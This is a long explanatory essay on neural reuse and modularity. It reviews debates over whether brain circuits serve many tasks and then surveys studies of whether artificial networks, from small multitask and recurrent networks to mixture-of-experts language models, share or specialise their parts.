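Accounts of the mind often rely on modules too. Huitzil and Huepe, for example, describe language as the joint work of specialised units for sound, grammar and meaning. The psychologist Michael Anderson, in *Neural reuse* (2010), argues that the brain has few regions dedicated to such tasks. He thinks evolution often combines existing circuits in new ways instead of building new ones, and that these circuits keep their earlier functions. Broca's area, known for its role in language, is also active when people prepare, recognise or imitate movements.

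Anderson's main evidence comes from 1,469 brain-scanning experiments in 11 domains, including vision, language, emotion, mathematics and the control of action. Each experiment subtracted the activity during a control task, to remove activity caused by just seeing the stimuli or pressing a button. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the 11 domains. He found the same pattern when he divided the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions.

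If one experiment is enough to count a region as active in a domain, false positives could produce much of the result. With the experiments spread evenly, each domain would have about 134. A region with a one per cent chance of appearing in each experiment by accident would then appear at least once in about eight of the 11 domains. Each of the 1,000 small regions also contains millions of neurons, so two tasks could activate the same region without using the same cells. *Network Modularity as a Foundation for Neural Reuse* (2022) likewise argues that the evidence is not enough to support the theory's fundamental principles.

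Anderson also cites a smaller experiment that does not depend on pooling hundreds of studies. Its researchers had matched the eight modules of ACT-R, a theory of cognition, with eight brain regions. Each region responded to more than one of the factors they varied.

If evolution reuses old circuits, older brain regions should have more uses because they have been available for longer. Anderson tested this by treating regions further back in the brain as older, which he calls an oversimplification. Those regions were active in somewhat more domains (a correlation of about 0.3 in magnitude). Recently evolved abilities should also use more widely scattered regions, because the useful circuits are unlikely to be next to each other. Activity was most scattered for language and least scattered for attention. The domains shared many regions, but each had its own pattern of regions active together.

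Anderson argues that each local circuit performs one fixed operation, its "working", but contributes to many tasks, its "uses". He infers this from how the regions involved in a single ability are scattered across the cortex. Long connections take more material and energy than short ones, so if any patch of cortex could easily take on any job, each ability would have stayed in one place. The scatter is only indirect evidence for his theory, because language involves hearing, movement and memory, and so might draw on distant regions even if some of them performed different operations in different tasks.

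### Which modules does reuse rule out?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that the mind consists mostly of modules, and he accepts that they often share parts. He compares a modular mind to a hi-fi system, whose owner can replace the speakers without replacing the tape deck. Anderson objects that systems that share parts cannot be modified separately. He compares the brain to a boom-box in which the radio and the tape player use the same chips, so changing a chip to improve the radio may also affect the tape player. He cites findings that practising movements affects language processing, and that children understand a text better if they handle objects. Separate systems that exchange signals would also produce these effects, so the findings do not establish that the systems share circuits.

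Sharing could also cause tasks to interfere with one another. Anderson replies that an animal rarely faces all its problems at once, so it can use the same circuit for different purposes at different times. People do run into bottlenecks when they have to do many things at the same time, such as when they operate complicated machinery.

Brain damage provides the best-known evidence for dedicated modules. Some patients lose one ability and keep another, while others show the reverse. The psychologist Max Coltheart treats the existence of anatomical modules in the brain as a basic assumption of research on such patients. Anderson replies that localised damage can cause specific losses even in non-modular systems, and that most patients have more than one problem.

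In *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse*, Zerilli takes the selective losses more seriously but explains them by redundancy. Suppose the brain has two copies of a circuit, one that contributes to reading and one to recognising faces. Damage to one copy could impair reading alone, even though both copies perform the same operation. Selective losses may therefore be evidence of copying, and they do not show how much reuse there is elsewhere.

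Zerilli also holds that the evidence for reuse has forced cognitive scientists to revise what they mean by a module. Reuse rules out parts dedicated to one domain, such as language, but a part that performs one operation can serve many domains. Anderson's circuits would be modules in this sense, because their workings are fixed. Toskos Dils and Flusberg (2010) therefore argue in *Massive redeployment or distributed modularity?* that Anderson's theory is open to some of the same criticisms as modular theories.

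Stanley and De Brigard (2016), in *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse*, also question the supposed conflict between modularity and reuse, but for a different reason. Network neuroscience treats brain regions as nodes and links those that have direct connections or correlated activity. The field defines a module by its structure, as a cluster of strongly linked regions, and such a cluster can serve many tasks. It might even make reuse easier, because if outside regions have little influence on its internal activity, it can keep working in the same way with different regions.

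Much of the dispute therefore comes from different uses of one word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) traces a similar split to evolutionary psychologists, who adopted a looser definition than the philosopher Jerry Fodor had given in 1983 and found modules in more of the mind. In the debate over reuse, the main senses are these:

| What counts as a module | Who relies on this sense | Does widespread reuse count against it? |
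|---|---|---|
| A small region dedicated to one high-level task | Coltheart, with Anderson arguing that the brain lacks such regions | Yes |
| A subsystem that can change without affecting others | Carruthers | Yes, if the subsystems share circuits |
| A part that performs one operation, whatever the task | Zerilli | No |
| A cluster of strongly linked regions | Stanley and De Brigard | No |

Scans that show only where activity occurs cannot distinguish between these views, since nearly all the views allow for overlap. To test for a fixed operation, researchers would have to specify it in advance, because a vague proposal, such as that Broca's area "processes sequences", would fit almost any result. If the proposal is that Broca's area puts items in order, its neurons should respond to the order of hand movements by the same rule as to the order of words. Briefly disrupting the area should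 also cause ordering errors in both tasks, while leaving people able to produce each word and movement on its own.

Recordings from single neurons could also show that the two tasks use different cells. The region would then contain neighbouring parts, each dedicated to one task, that a scanner cannot tell apart. Alternatively, the same cells might follow a different rule in each task, so the brain would be reusing the tissue but not the solution.

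If clusters of regions stayed together from task to task while combining with different partners, that would support the idea that modularity makes reuse possible. If they broke up and re-formed with every task, only the individual regions would be candidates for reusable modules.

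## Do networks trained on several tasks reuse their parts?

Artificial networks are easier to examine than brains because a researcher can record every neuron and remove any weight. Designers build some reuse into these networks by making them apply the same weights in many places. Whether training adds more reuse seems to depend largely on where the data for each task enter and leave the network.

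### Reuse by design

A convolutional network, often used for images, slides small filters across a picture and applies the same weights at every position. If training produces an edge detector, it therefore works everywhere in the image. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a convolutional network on colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Its first layer has 32 filters, each covering a 3-by-3 patch in three colours, which takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 = 864 weights. Separate filters for each of the 1,024 positions would take 884,736 weights.

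Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every time step to the new input and to their own previous activity. In a transformer, each attention head and MLP block uses the same weights for every token in a text.

A network's architecture limits how it can reuse its parts. Csordás and colleagues point out that a transformer can use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d, because it can compute them side by side in the same layer. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer. That layer normally has different weights, so the transformer must learn multiplication again there. A recurrent network could use one multiplier for both steps, but only if it learns to send the first result back to the multiplier's input.

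### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues tested networks for specialisation and reuse, two properties that people often expect to occur together. A network has specialisation if it uses different weights for different functions, and reuse if it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function.

In one study, researchers trained each network on a whole task and then used masks to find the weights that each subtask needed. They also inverted the masks, which removed exactly the weights that a subtask's mask had kept.

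In the test for specialisation, a network received two two-digit numbers and a signal to add or multiply them, and had to output only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, which made it easy for them to share weights. In the test for reuse, another network received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d. Each pair had its own input and output units, but a single adder would have been enough. Feedforward networks, which pass signals through their layers once, received one pair at a time because they could not have used one adder for both pairs at once.

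The table gives the feedforward networks' accuracy in per cent. The "first operation" is addition in the first experiment and a + b in the second. Guessing would be right about 1 per cent of the time.

| Weights left in the network | Addition | Multiplication | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first operation's | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Only the second operation's | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
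| All but the first operation's | 13 | 69 | 20 | 94 |
| All but the second operation's | 20 | 17 | 92 | 21 |

The network's weights specialised only partly for addition and multiplication. Neither operation worked with only the other's weights, but removing the weights for multiplication also ruined addition, so addition needed some of them. The overlap was largest in the input and output layers. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, the two operations were harder to separate, and removing the weights for addition cut multiplication's accuracy to 6 per cent.

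The weights used for the two additions barely overlapped, so the network had learned to add separately for each pair instead of reusing one adder. The separation was even clearer in the LSTM. Without the weights for the first pair, it got 2 per cent of the first pair's sums right and all of the second pair's. Presenting the pairs one after the other, so that the LSTM could use the same adder twice, made no difference.

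Csordás and colleagues tested whether the masks could detect sharing. They took a trained feedforward network and copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers, those between input and output. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers. The test also shows that the network had room for the shared solution, and that training had not found it.

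When Csordás and colleagues removed one pair's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers whole, the network still got about 90 per cent of that pair's sums right. They could not explain this. The network apparently contained spare adders, so a mask may identify only one of several sets of weights that can do the addition. But spare adders would be further copies, so they would not show that the pairs share one.

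A network also shared few weights when it learned a series of tasks. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a new way. A new first layer could undo the shuffling, so all the later layers could stay the same. Csordás and colleagues gave every task a new first layer and froze the weights that earlier tasks had used. Even so, fewer than 20 per cent of the weights in the later layers were shared while the network still had plenty of free ones. Sharing increased only as the free weights ran out.

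For the photograph classifiers, the researchers trained masks on all the classes but one. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a simple network and by almost 100 per cent for some classes in a much deeper one, with little effect on the other classes. So a network that reuses every filter across the image may still keep separate weights for separate classes. The drop may overstate this separation, because training a mask without aeroplanes favours removing weights that support the answer "aeroplane", even if other classes could also use them.

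In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) also used masks and found that vision and language models often solve subtasks in subnetworks that can be disabled separately. This is evidence of specialisation in a wider range of models, but a subnetwork that does one job might not do it everywhere the model needs it.

### Why sharing is hard to learn

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing, or getting data to the shared part in a form it can use. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving data. The weights that carry a signal also transform it, so two routes into the same part will usually deliver the data in different codes.

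The double addition shows how this happens. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the inputs for the two pairs. Before its non-linear step, the first layer computes

$$W_1x_1 + W_2x_2$$

plus a constant, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights for each pair. Since one of the inputs is always zero, the later layers can treat the pairs identically if $W_1 = W_2$. But the two sets of weights start from different random values. An example from the first pair changes only $W_1$, and an example from the second changes only $W_2$. Making them equal would not reduce the error, because two separate adders also give perfect answers. The output weights have the same problem.

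A follow-up study, *CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022), found direct evidence of mismatched codes. The researchers trained networks to apply chains of functions to one of eight symbols. For instance, "d a b 3" means applying b to the symbol 3, then a to the result, then d. They divided the functions into two groups and trained the networks on chains that stayed within one group. The test chains alternated between groups, so all the functions had appeared in training but their combinations had not.

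Only 20 per cent of the transformers reached 95 per cent accuracy on the test chains. The Neural Data Router, a variant designed for problems like this, did so in 32 per cent of runs. In a failed run, the router represented the symbol 6 with one pattern of activity when a function in the first group produced it and another when a function in the second group did. The functions in each group had never received the other group's pattern as an input. In successful runs, all the functions used the same pattern for each symbol, which gave them a common interface that the failed networks lacked.

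Training can produce a shared code if the tasks require one, but it may take a lot of data. In another version of the experiment, some functions received symbols from both groups during training, which favored a shared code. The router reached perfect accuracy on new combinations only when 16 of the 32 functions were trained this way and each had seen about six of the eight symbols from both groups. An LSTM that reads the chain in both directions had less trouble, solving the alternating chains in every run.

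### Shared motifs in recurrent networks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found far more reuse. They built on Yang and colleagues (2019), who trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. Each network receives directions on a circle through two sets of inputs, called modalities, which could represent motion and colour. Another input identifies the task, which might be to respond in the direction of the stimulus, in the opposite direction, or only after a delay.

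Yang and colleagues found that many networks developed clusters of neurons that were active in tasks with a common step. In two of the tasks, the network had to base a decision on one modality and ignore the other. In the network they examined, one group of neurons handled the first modality, another handled the second, and a third took part in both decisions. Disabling the first group ruined performance only on the task that relied on its modality, while disabling the third impaired performance on all the decision tasks. The network therefore had both specialised parts and a reused part.

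The networks could also perform some tasks when given a combination of the instructions for other tasks. Adding the signals for "respond in the opposite direction" and "respond after a delay", then subtracting the one for "respond", made a network respond in the opposite direction after a delay. The same method failed for tasks that required judging whether two stimuli matched.

To find out what the clusters were doing, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. For example, a network that has to remember a direction develops a ring of fixed points. When the stimulus disappears, the network's activity settles at the point on the ring that corresponds to the direction. The researchers call an arrangement like this, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

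To find out whether two tasks use the same motif, they changed the input from one task's signal to the other's in about 20 steps and tracked the fixed points. If a fixed point moved smoothly from its place in one task to its place in the other, they counted the motif as shared. If it jumped or changed from stable to unstable, they took this as evidence of separate motifs, though a different path between the two signals might still have connected the motifs.

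In networks trained on 15 tasks, the tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring, and two tasks that required remembering a category shared a pair of fixed points. But responding immediately in the direction of a stimulus and responding in the opposite direction after a delay used different motifs, although both tasks had the same inputs and outputs. A few tasks had steps so unusual that no other task used their motifs.

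Disabling clusters of neurons confirmed that the motifs mattered. Disabling one cluster reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response. The network still processed the stimulus almost normally, but when it had to respond, the ring no longer moved to where it could affect the output neurons. Disabling a cluster for opposite responses had little effect on activity in tasks with ordinary responses.

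The network could also reuse its motifs for new tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on 14 tasks, leaving out a fifteenth that required remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. They then froze the existing weights and trained only the connections from a new task signal. In a network of 256 neurons, this adjusts 256 numbers and leaves the 65,536 recurrent weights fixed, so the network could not forget the old tasks. It learned the new task quickly. Training beforehand on two tasks worked about as well, as long as one involved opposite responses and the other involved memory. If neither involved opposite responses, learning was slow and unreliable, but the network could still reuse its memory ring while it developed a new motif for the missing step.

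*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. The networks used largely overlapping patterns of activity for four of the tasks and a nearly separate set for the fifth, which required working memory because it presented the options one after another.

### Reuse without dedicated neurons

Whether the shared motifs belong to particular neurons depends on the function each neuron applies to its input. More than 80 per cent of the networks that Yang and colleagues trained with ReLU or softplus neurons had over five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with neurons that level off at a maximum, such as tanh neurons, had only two, the method's minimum. Saha and colleagues later found a similar contrast for two tasks with nothing in common, with 74 per cent of the neurons in a softplus network specialising in one task or the other, compared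 with 30 per cent in a tanh network.

Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of tasks in tanh networks, but the groups did not use separate sets of neurons. They suggest that a network keeps motifs from interfering by giving them patterns of activity at right angles to each other. Two patterns are at right angles if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding the products gives zero. When activity cannot be negative, as with softplus, none of the products can be negative, so the sum is zero only if no neuron is active in both patterns. Tanh activity can be negative, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both patterns use both neurons.

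The tanh networks reuse motifs across tasks without giving each motif its own neurons, so they are a working example of the mixed design that the algebra allowed.

### Built-in modules that do not specialise

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks with two structural modules and tested whether training would lead each to specialise. Each module was a recurrent network of 25 neurons that received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). An efficient solution would be for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module only that digit's parity.

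Every neuron in a module connected to every other, and Béna and Goodman varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules. For such a network,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

so Q can be at most 0.5. To measure specialisation, they tested how much each module's activity revealed about each digit, including with a new readout trained to identify the digits. Modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum.

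The formula suggests why. Q is 0.4 when $p$ is 1/9, which leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Reducing these to a single connection each way raises Q by only about 0.1, to 0.498. A score near 0.4 sounds highly modular but still leaves plenty of connections to carry information about each module's input to the other.

These measures are a demanding test of specialisation. If one module recognises a digit and sends the answer to the other, the digit becomes readable in both, and both look less specialised, even though only one did the recognising. The experiments therefore show that the modules shared information, but they don't rule out a division of labour.

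Specialisation also depended on the inputs. When the two digits were usually the same, the modules did not specialise, because each digit carried most of the information a module needed about the other. They specialised more when the two modules received letters from different parts of the alphabet.

Scarce resources also helped the modules specialise. If each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between them mattered most. If both modules received both digits, their size mattered more, and they began to specialise when each became too small to recognise two digits by itself. Even then, specialisation could change from moment to moment. Modules with many connections between them stopped specialising as soon as they began to communicate, and if only one digit was visible at first, both modules processed it.

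### Why these results are compatible

Csordás and colleagues gave their two additions separate inputs and outputs, so sharing one adder would have required matching codes at both the adder's input and its output. In the networks of Yang and Driscoll, all tasks use the same output neurons, and most also share their inputs. A remembered direction has to reach the same outputs whichever task is running, which favors using one code for it across tasks.

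The two modalities are a useful test of this explanation because they have separate inputs but lead to the same outputs. Disabling one cluster harmed tasks that used the first modality, and disabling another harmed tasks that used the second. But two tasks that differed only in modality stored the result on the same ring. The networks kept the early processing separate and shared the later part. So they can learn to route data from two places into one part, at least when a common output favors this.

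A network whose tasks share inputs and outputs can still keep some steps separate, as the motifs for immediate and delayed responses show. Shared inputs and outputs seem to make sharing easy, and the tasks then determine which steps are worth sharing. The number of tasks probably matters too. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that training on many tasks leads networks to represent the underlying variables in a general form, even if only a fraction of the tasks are closely related to those variables. A network trained on only two additions has much less pressure to find a general code.

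When networks were short of capacity, Csordás and colleagues saw more sharing, whereas Béna and Goodman saw more specialisation. These results are compatible because in both cases a shortage removes duplicates. A network without room for two adders has to share one, and two modules that are each too small to recognise both digits have to divide the digits between them. Scarcity cannot be the only cause of reuse, because Driscoll and colleagues found that motifs remained shared in networks nearly ten times as large and without noise. Where the outputs already favour a common code, a second copy may add little.

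The studies also tracked different things. Csordás and colleagues tracked individual weights, because two functions can use the same neurons but different connections. Driscoll and colleagues tracked patterns of activity and disabled whole neurons. A weight mask for each task might show less sharing in Driscoll and colleagues' networks than the motifs suggest.

One could test the routing explanation by giving a network like Driscoll's a second set of inputs and outputs and assigning half of the memory tasks to that set. If routing is the main obstacle, the network should develop two rings, one for each set. Adding a few tasks that receive a direction through one set's inputs and report it through the other's outputs should then merge the rings.

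## What makes training produce reusable modules?

Ordinary training rewards a network only for right answers, and a network with tangled or duplicated parts can be as accurate as a modular one. Researchers who want reusable modules therefore add a training pressure against tangling or duplication, choose suitable training data, or build the modules in from the start. A reusable module has to be separate enough to work without most of the network and has to serve more than one task. The methods tried so far have mostly been better at separating modules than at getting tasks to share them.

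### A penalty on weights

In simulated evolution, penalizing connections can produce modules even when the goal stays the same. The nearest equivalent in gradient descent is a penalty on the size of the weights. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* describes its effect on a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The network received two strings of seven binary digits, a and b, and learned five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The rules shared the inputs and hidden layers, but each had its own output neurons.

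To measure specialisation, the researchers estimated how much the removal of each weight would change the output for each rule. For every rule they kept the quarter of the weights in each layer that mattered most. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, the weight's score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}.$$

A weight scores 0 if it matters equally to all five rules, 0.375 if it matters equally to only two, and 1 if it matters to only one. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with important weights counting for more.

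Without a penalty on the weights' absolute size, the median score in the deepest block of hidden-layer weights was 0.28. With a strong penalty it was 0.88, about what a weight would score if 95 per cent of its importance were in one rule and the rest in another. Doubling that penalty did not raise the score further. In the first block, most of the important weights still served several rules. The penalty thus separated the rules near the outputs, which they do not share, but left weights shared near the inputs, which all the rules need.

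A penalty on squared weights had a weaker effect, as we might expect from the two-by-two matrices in the evolutionary models. It left the deep layers less specialised, and the parts extracted for each rule were larger and less accurate.

The researchers could recombine the extracted parts to compute a(a + b) without retraining even when the networks had been trained without any penalty, although those parts were much larger. With a strong penalty, the recombined parts were compact and did at least as well as the whole original network. Because the researchers connected the parts themselves, the test doesn't show that the original network used its own adder when it computed a(a + b).

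In principle, a penalty should encourage that kind of reuse too, since two adders need twice the weights of one. But in the double-addition network of Csordás and colleagues, merging the two adders would require the input and output weights of both pairs to change together, and the error might rise before the saving appeared. Training that network with a sparsity penalty would show whether the saving is large enough to make it use one adder for both additions.

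Task-specific parts also appeared with logical rules, with images of digits and in a small transformer. In each case, though, the researchers chose the tasks and gave each one its own outputs. Most training data, such as ordinary text, are not labelled by task.

### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, added random noise to the activity of every hidden neuron during training instead of penalising the weights. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different non-linear function of one input. When the noise had the same strength at every level of activity, the network mixed the four inputs and unmixed them later. When the variance of the noise grew with activity, as it does in many biological neurons, the connections separated into four groups,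 one for each function.

For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected squared error of

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_j |h_j|^{\alpha} \sum_i W_{ij}^2,$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of hidden neuron $j$, $W_{ij}$ is its weight to output $i$, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the variance grows with activity. If $\alpha$ is 0, activity drops out and only a penalty on squared weights remains. Rotating the hidden activity leaves that penalty unchanged, so mixing costs nothing.

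Larger values of $\alpha$ can make mixing expensive, but not always. Take a linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs. In a modular version, each hidden neuron carries one input. In a mixed version, the neurons carry $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The squared outgoing weights of every neuron add up to 1 in both versions, so the extra error depends only on activity:

| Inputs | Activity, modular | Activity, mixed | Extra error if α = 1 | Extra error if α = 2 |
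|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 | modular 1, mixed 1.41 | 1 for both |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 | modular 2, mixed 1.41 | 2 for both |

With α = 1, separation helps only if the inputs are rarely active together. With α = 2, it never helps in this linear network. This matches the experiments, in which a linear network trained with α = 2 stayed mixed, while one trained with α = 1 and a single active input per example became modular.

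The main experiment needed no such restriction because its neurons were non-linear. They used leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative signals to a tenth of their size. Tanh neurons produced connections that were much less modular, as they did in the recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks.

Qian and colleagues got the same result without noise by adding a similar formula to the training objective as a penalty. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training, also worked, here with a probability of 5 per cent. The error it causes in a neuron is the neuron's whole activity, so the variance of the error grows with the square of activity. By contrast, a penalty on absolute weights made the connections of a linear copying network sparse but not modular, which is a reason not to treat sparse networks as modular. This does not contradict the arithmetic results, which concern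 the rules each weight affects and not whether connections form clusters.

The number of examples needed to find the modules grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. To learn that an output doesn't depend on some input, a flexible network needs examples that lie close together and differ in that input. If "close" means within a fifth of each input's range, two inputs give 25 regions to fill with examples, and six inputs give 15,625. A learner given the structure in advance would need only enough examples for one function at a time.

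Qian and colleagues therefore built the separation in from the start. Their network processed two inputs in separate modules before combining them. It learned a bell-shaped function of both inputs from examples in which the inputs had the same sign, and usually gave correct answers when the signs differed. A fully connected network did not, and neither did a network with an equally narrow middle layer but a first layer that mixed the inputs. Keeping the inputs separate therefore mattered, not just the narrow middle layer. Even the modular network failed in two or three runs out of 20, in which it found a different function that fitted the training examples equally well.

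None of this involves reuse, because the four functions in the main experiment had nothing in common.

### Which variables get their own neurons

The penalty for scrambling a shared part's outputs with an invertible matrix is no longer negligible when neurons cannot have negative activity and activity uses energy. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such neurons should each represent one variable in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*.

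Suppose two uncorrelated variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both average zero and range from −1 to 1. A neuron for $s_1$ alone must add a constant of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, and so must a neuron for $s_2$. A neuron that carries $s_1 + s_2$ needs a constant $b$ equal to the size of the lowest value that the sum ever takes. Energy is the average squared activity. The variances of the variables contribute equally to both designs, so the mixed neuron is cheaper only if

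$$b^2 < 1^2 + 1^2.$$

If both variables are sometimes −1 at the same time, $b$ is 2, and mixing them has a penalty of 4, compared with 2 for keeping them separate. If their sum never falls below −1.2, the penalty for mixing is only 1.44. The best choice therefore depends on whether the variables reach their extremes together. If every combination of extreme values occurs in the data, the representation with the lowest penalty gives each variable its own neurons, even if some combinations are much more common than others, so the variables need not be statistically independent.

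Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for linear networks that must store the variables and recover them perfectly. In one of their datasets, removing a single example changed the best representation from separate to mixed. They also tested non-linear networks on images with one bright pixel. Each network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied there. When all combinations were equally common, hidden neurons specialised in region or position. Removing combinations at the corners of the nine-by-nine grid made the neurons mix the two. Correlations that made the variables just as dependent but kept the corners had a smaller effect, as did removing the diagonal.

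People who design training data can therefore check whether it includes examples that combine extreme values of two variables. Without such examples, a network's neurons may mix the variables, however much other data it receives. This prediction holds only under the energy costs and the ban on negative activity; without those constraints, the pixel network did not separate region from position even when the two were independent. A neuron with a single meaning is a convenient input for many later tasks, but the experiments do not test whether any later tasks share it.

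### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided one layer of an image classifier into four groups of neurons and made the groups compete. For each image, the group with the strongest response stayed on and the others were set to zero, so the classification error adjusted only the winning group in that layer. They added one term to the training objective to favour a clear winner for each image and a second to favour an equal number of wins for each group. Without the second term, a group that won slightly more often would get more training, respond more strongly and eventually win every image.

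The groups came to specialise in broad categories, such as dogs or vehicles, although the competition did not use the images' labels. On 100 classes of photographs, classes from the same category favoured the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. Rossigneux and Haroun measured how much information an image's class gives about the winning group, with a maximum score of 1.39 for four groups. The score was 0.65 with competition and 0.04 in an ordinary network, where the "winner" was the most active of four arbitrary blocks. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent with competition and 58.8 per cent without it.

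The ablation results were less impressive. The researchers assigned each class to the group that won most often for it, disabled one group at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on that group's own classes with the loss on the rest. The ordinary network is an essential comparison because disabling the group that responds most to a class will hurt that class to some extent in any network. Competition had a clear advantage only in the last of the three fully connected layers, where the difference between the two losses was 18.2 percentage points, against 6.8 in the ordinary network. In the middle layer, the difference was 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 without it.

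Another control shows that a part can specialise without being able to work alone. When all the groups stayed active during training, under the same pressure to compete, they still developed preferences for certain classes. But they worked poorly when only the winner was left on, because each had learned to rely on the others.

In single runs with four groups, competition reduced accuracy when Rossigneux and Haroun applied it to the first fully connected layer, but not when they applied it to either of the later two. They suggest that the early features are still too general to divide. That explanation fits the arithmetic network, where the first layer stayed shared.

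### Building in a known structure

Designers who know how a task breaks down can skip the search for modules. In *How Can Knowledge of a Task’s Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025) asked how much designers need to know, and compared a range of networks on simple tasks with a known structure. The networks ranged from dense ones, with no assumptions about the task built in, to ones whose modules followed the task's hierarchy and shared weights. Reusing modules significantly improved learning efficiency and performance on new examples, especially when data were scarce.

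Building in shared modules also removes the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues found. If a designer connects both pairs of numbers to one adder, training only has to teach the adder to add.

This requires knowing which subproblems recur and where their inputs come from, and that information is rarely available outside artificial tasks. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) tries to recover it from training by pruning connections from networks and analysing the structure that remains.

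Dividing a network into modules without this knowledge guarantees much less. *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (2023) points out that modular architectures are usually flexible enough to learn an undivided solution that models every combination of tasks seen in training. Boopathy and colleagues had to add a preliminary step to align their modules with the task.

### Mixture-of-experts models

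Many large language models have built-in modules of a looser sort. In a mixture-of-experts model, each transformer layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large block. For each token, a small component called the router assigns every expert a probability. Only the few experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. The model can therefore store far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Salatiello explains the general trade-off: if all modules contribute to every answer, gradient descent can train the whole system but running it takes a lot of computation, while all-or-nothing choices take little computation to run but need special training methods.

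This design is meant to save computation, and its experts are poor modules. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that experts in a standard model specialise in surface features such as prepositions or definite articles. A page of mathematics contains plenty of both, so its tokens use most of the experts. Someone who wants the model only for mathematics still has to keep nearly all of it.

Their model, EMO, differs from the standard one only in requiring all the tokens in a document to choose their experts from the same pool. During training, each layer applies this rule in four steps.

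1. The router calculates a probability for every expert and every token in the document.
2. It averages each expert's probability over all the tokens.
3. The experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
4. Each token uses the experts it rates highest within the pool.

In a layer with four experts, a pool of two, and one expert per token, the router might give one token the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) and another (0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.5). The averages are then (0.3, 0.4, 0.05, 0.25), so the pool contains the first two experts. The second token would have used the fourth expert in a standard model, but here it has to use the second. The training data doesn't label documents by subject, but because the text in a document usually stays on one subject, the rule encourages experts that often work together to specialise in related subjects.

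Mixture-of-experts models need a penalty to stop a few experts from handling almost all the tokens, much like the balance term in the competition study. When the penalty is applied to only a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens to spread over many experts, which conflicts with the pool rule. To make the method work, Wang and colleagues therefore balanced the experts' use over a much larger set of documents. They also chose a random pool size for each document, because a model trained with one size worked badly with others.

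EMO has 128 experts per layer, one of which processes every token. Each token also uses several of the others, so about 1 billion of the model's 14 billion parameters are active at a time. Wang and colleagues trained it and a standard model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. For each subject in two collections of exam questions, they used a few examples to find the most relevant experts and deleted the rest.

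| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

The standard model scored only 42.4 per cent on MMLU, the easier collection. Losing 15 points would leave it barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Its performance still fell sharply with a more elaborate way of choosing its experts. Adding the pool rule late in training made the standard model somewhat modular, but less so than EMO.

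Wang and colleagues describe the complete EMO as matching the standard model. It was slightly worse on four of the five sets of tests:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

These losses are small next to the benefit of being able to delete most of the experts, but they suggest that the pool rule hurts performance. Both models are weak by current standards, so the size of the trade-off in a much stronger model is unknown.

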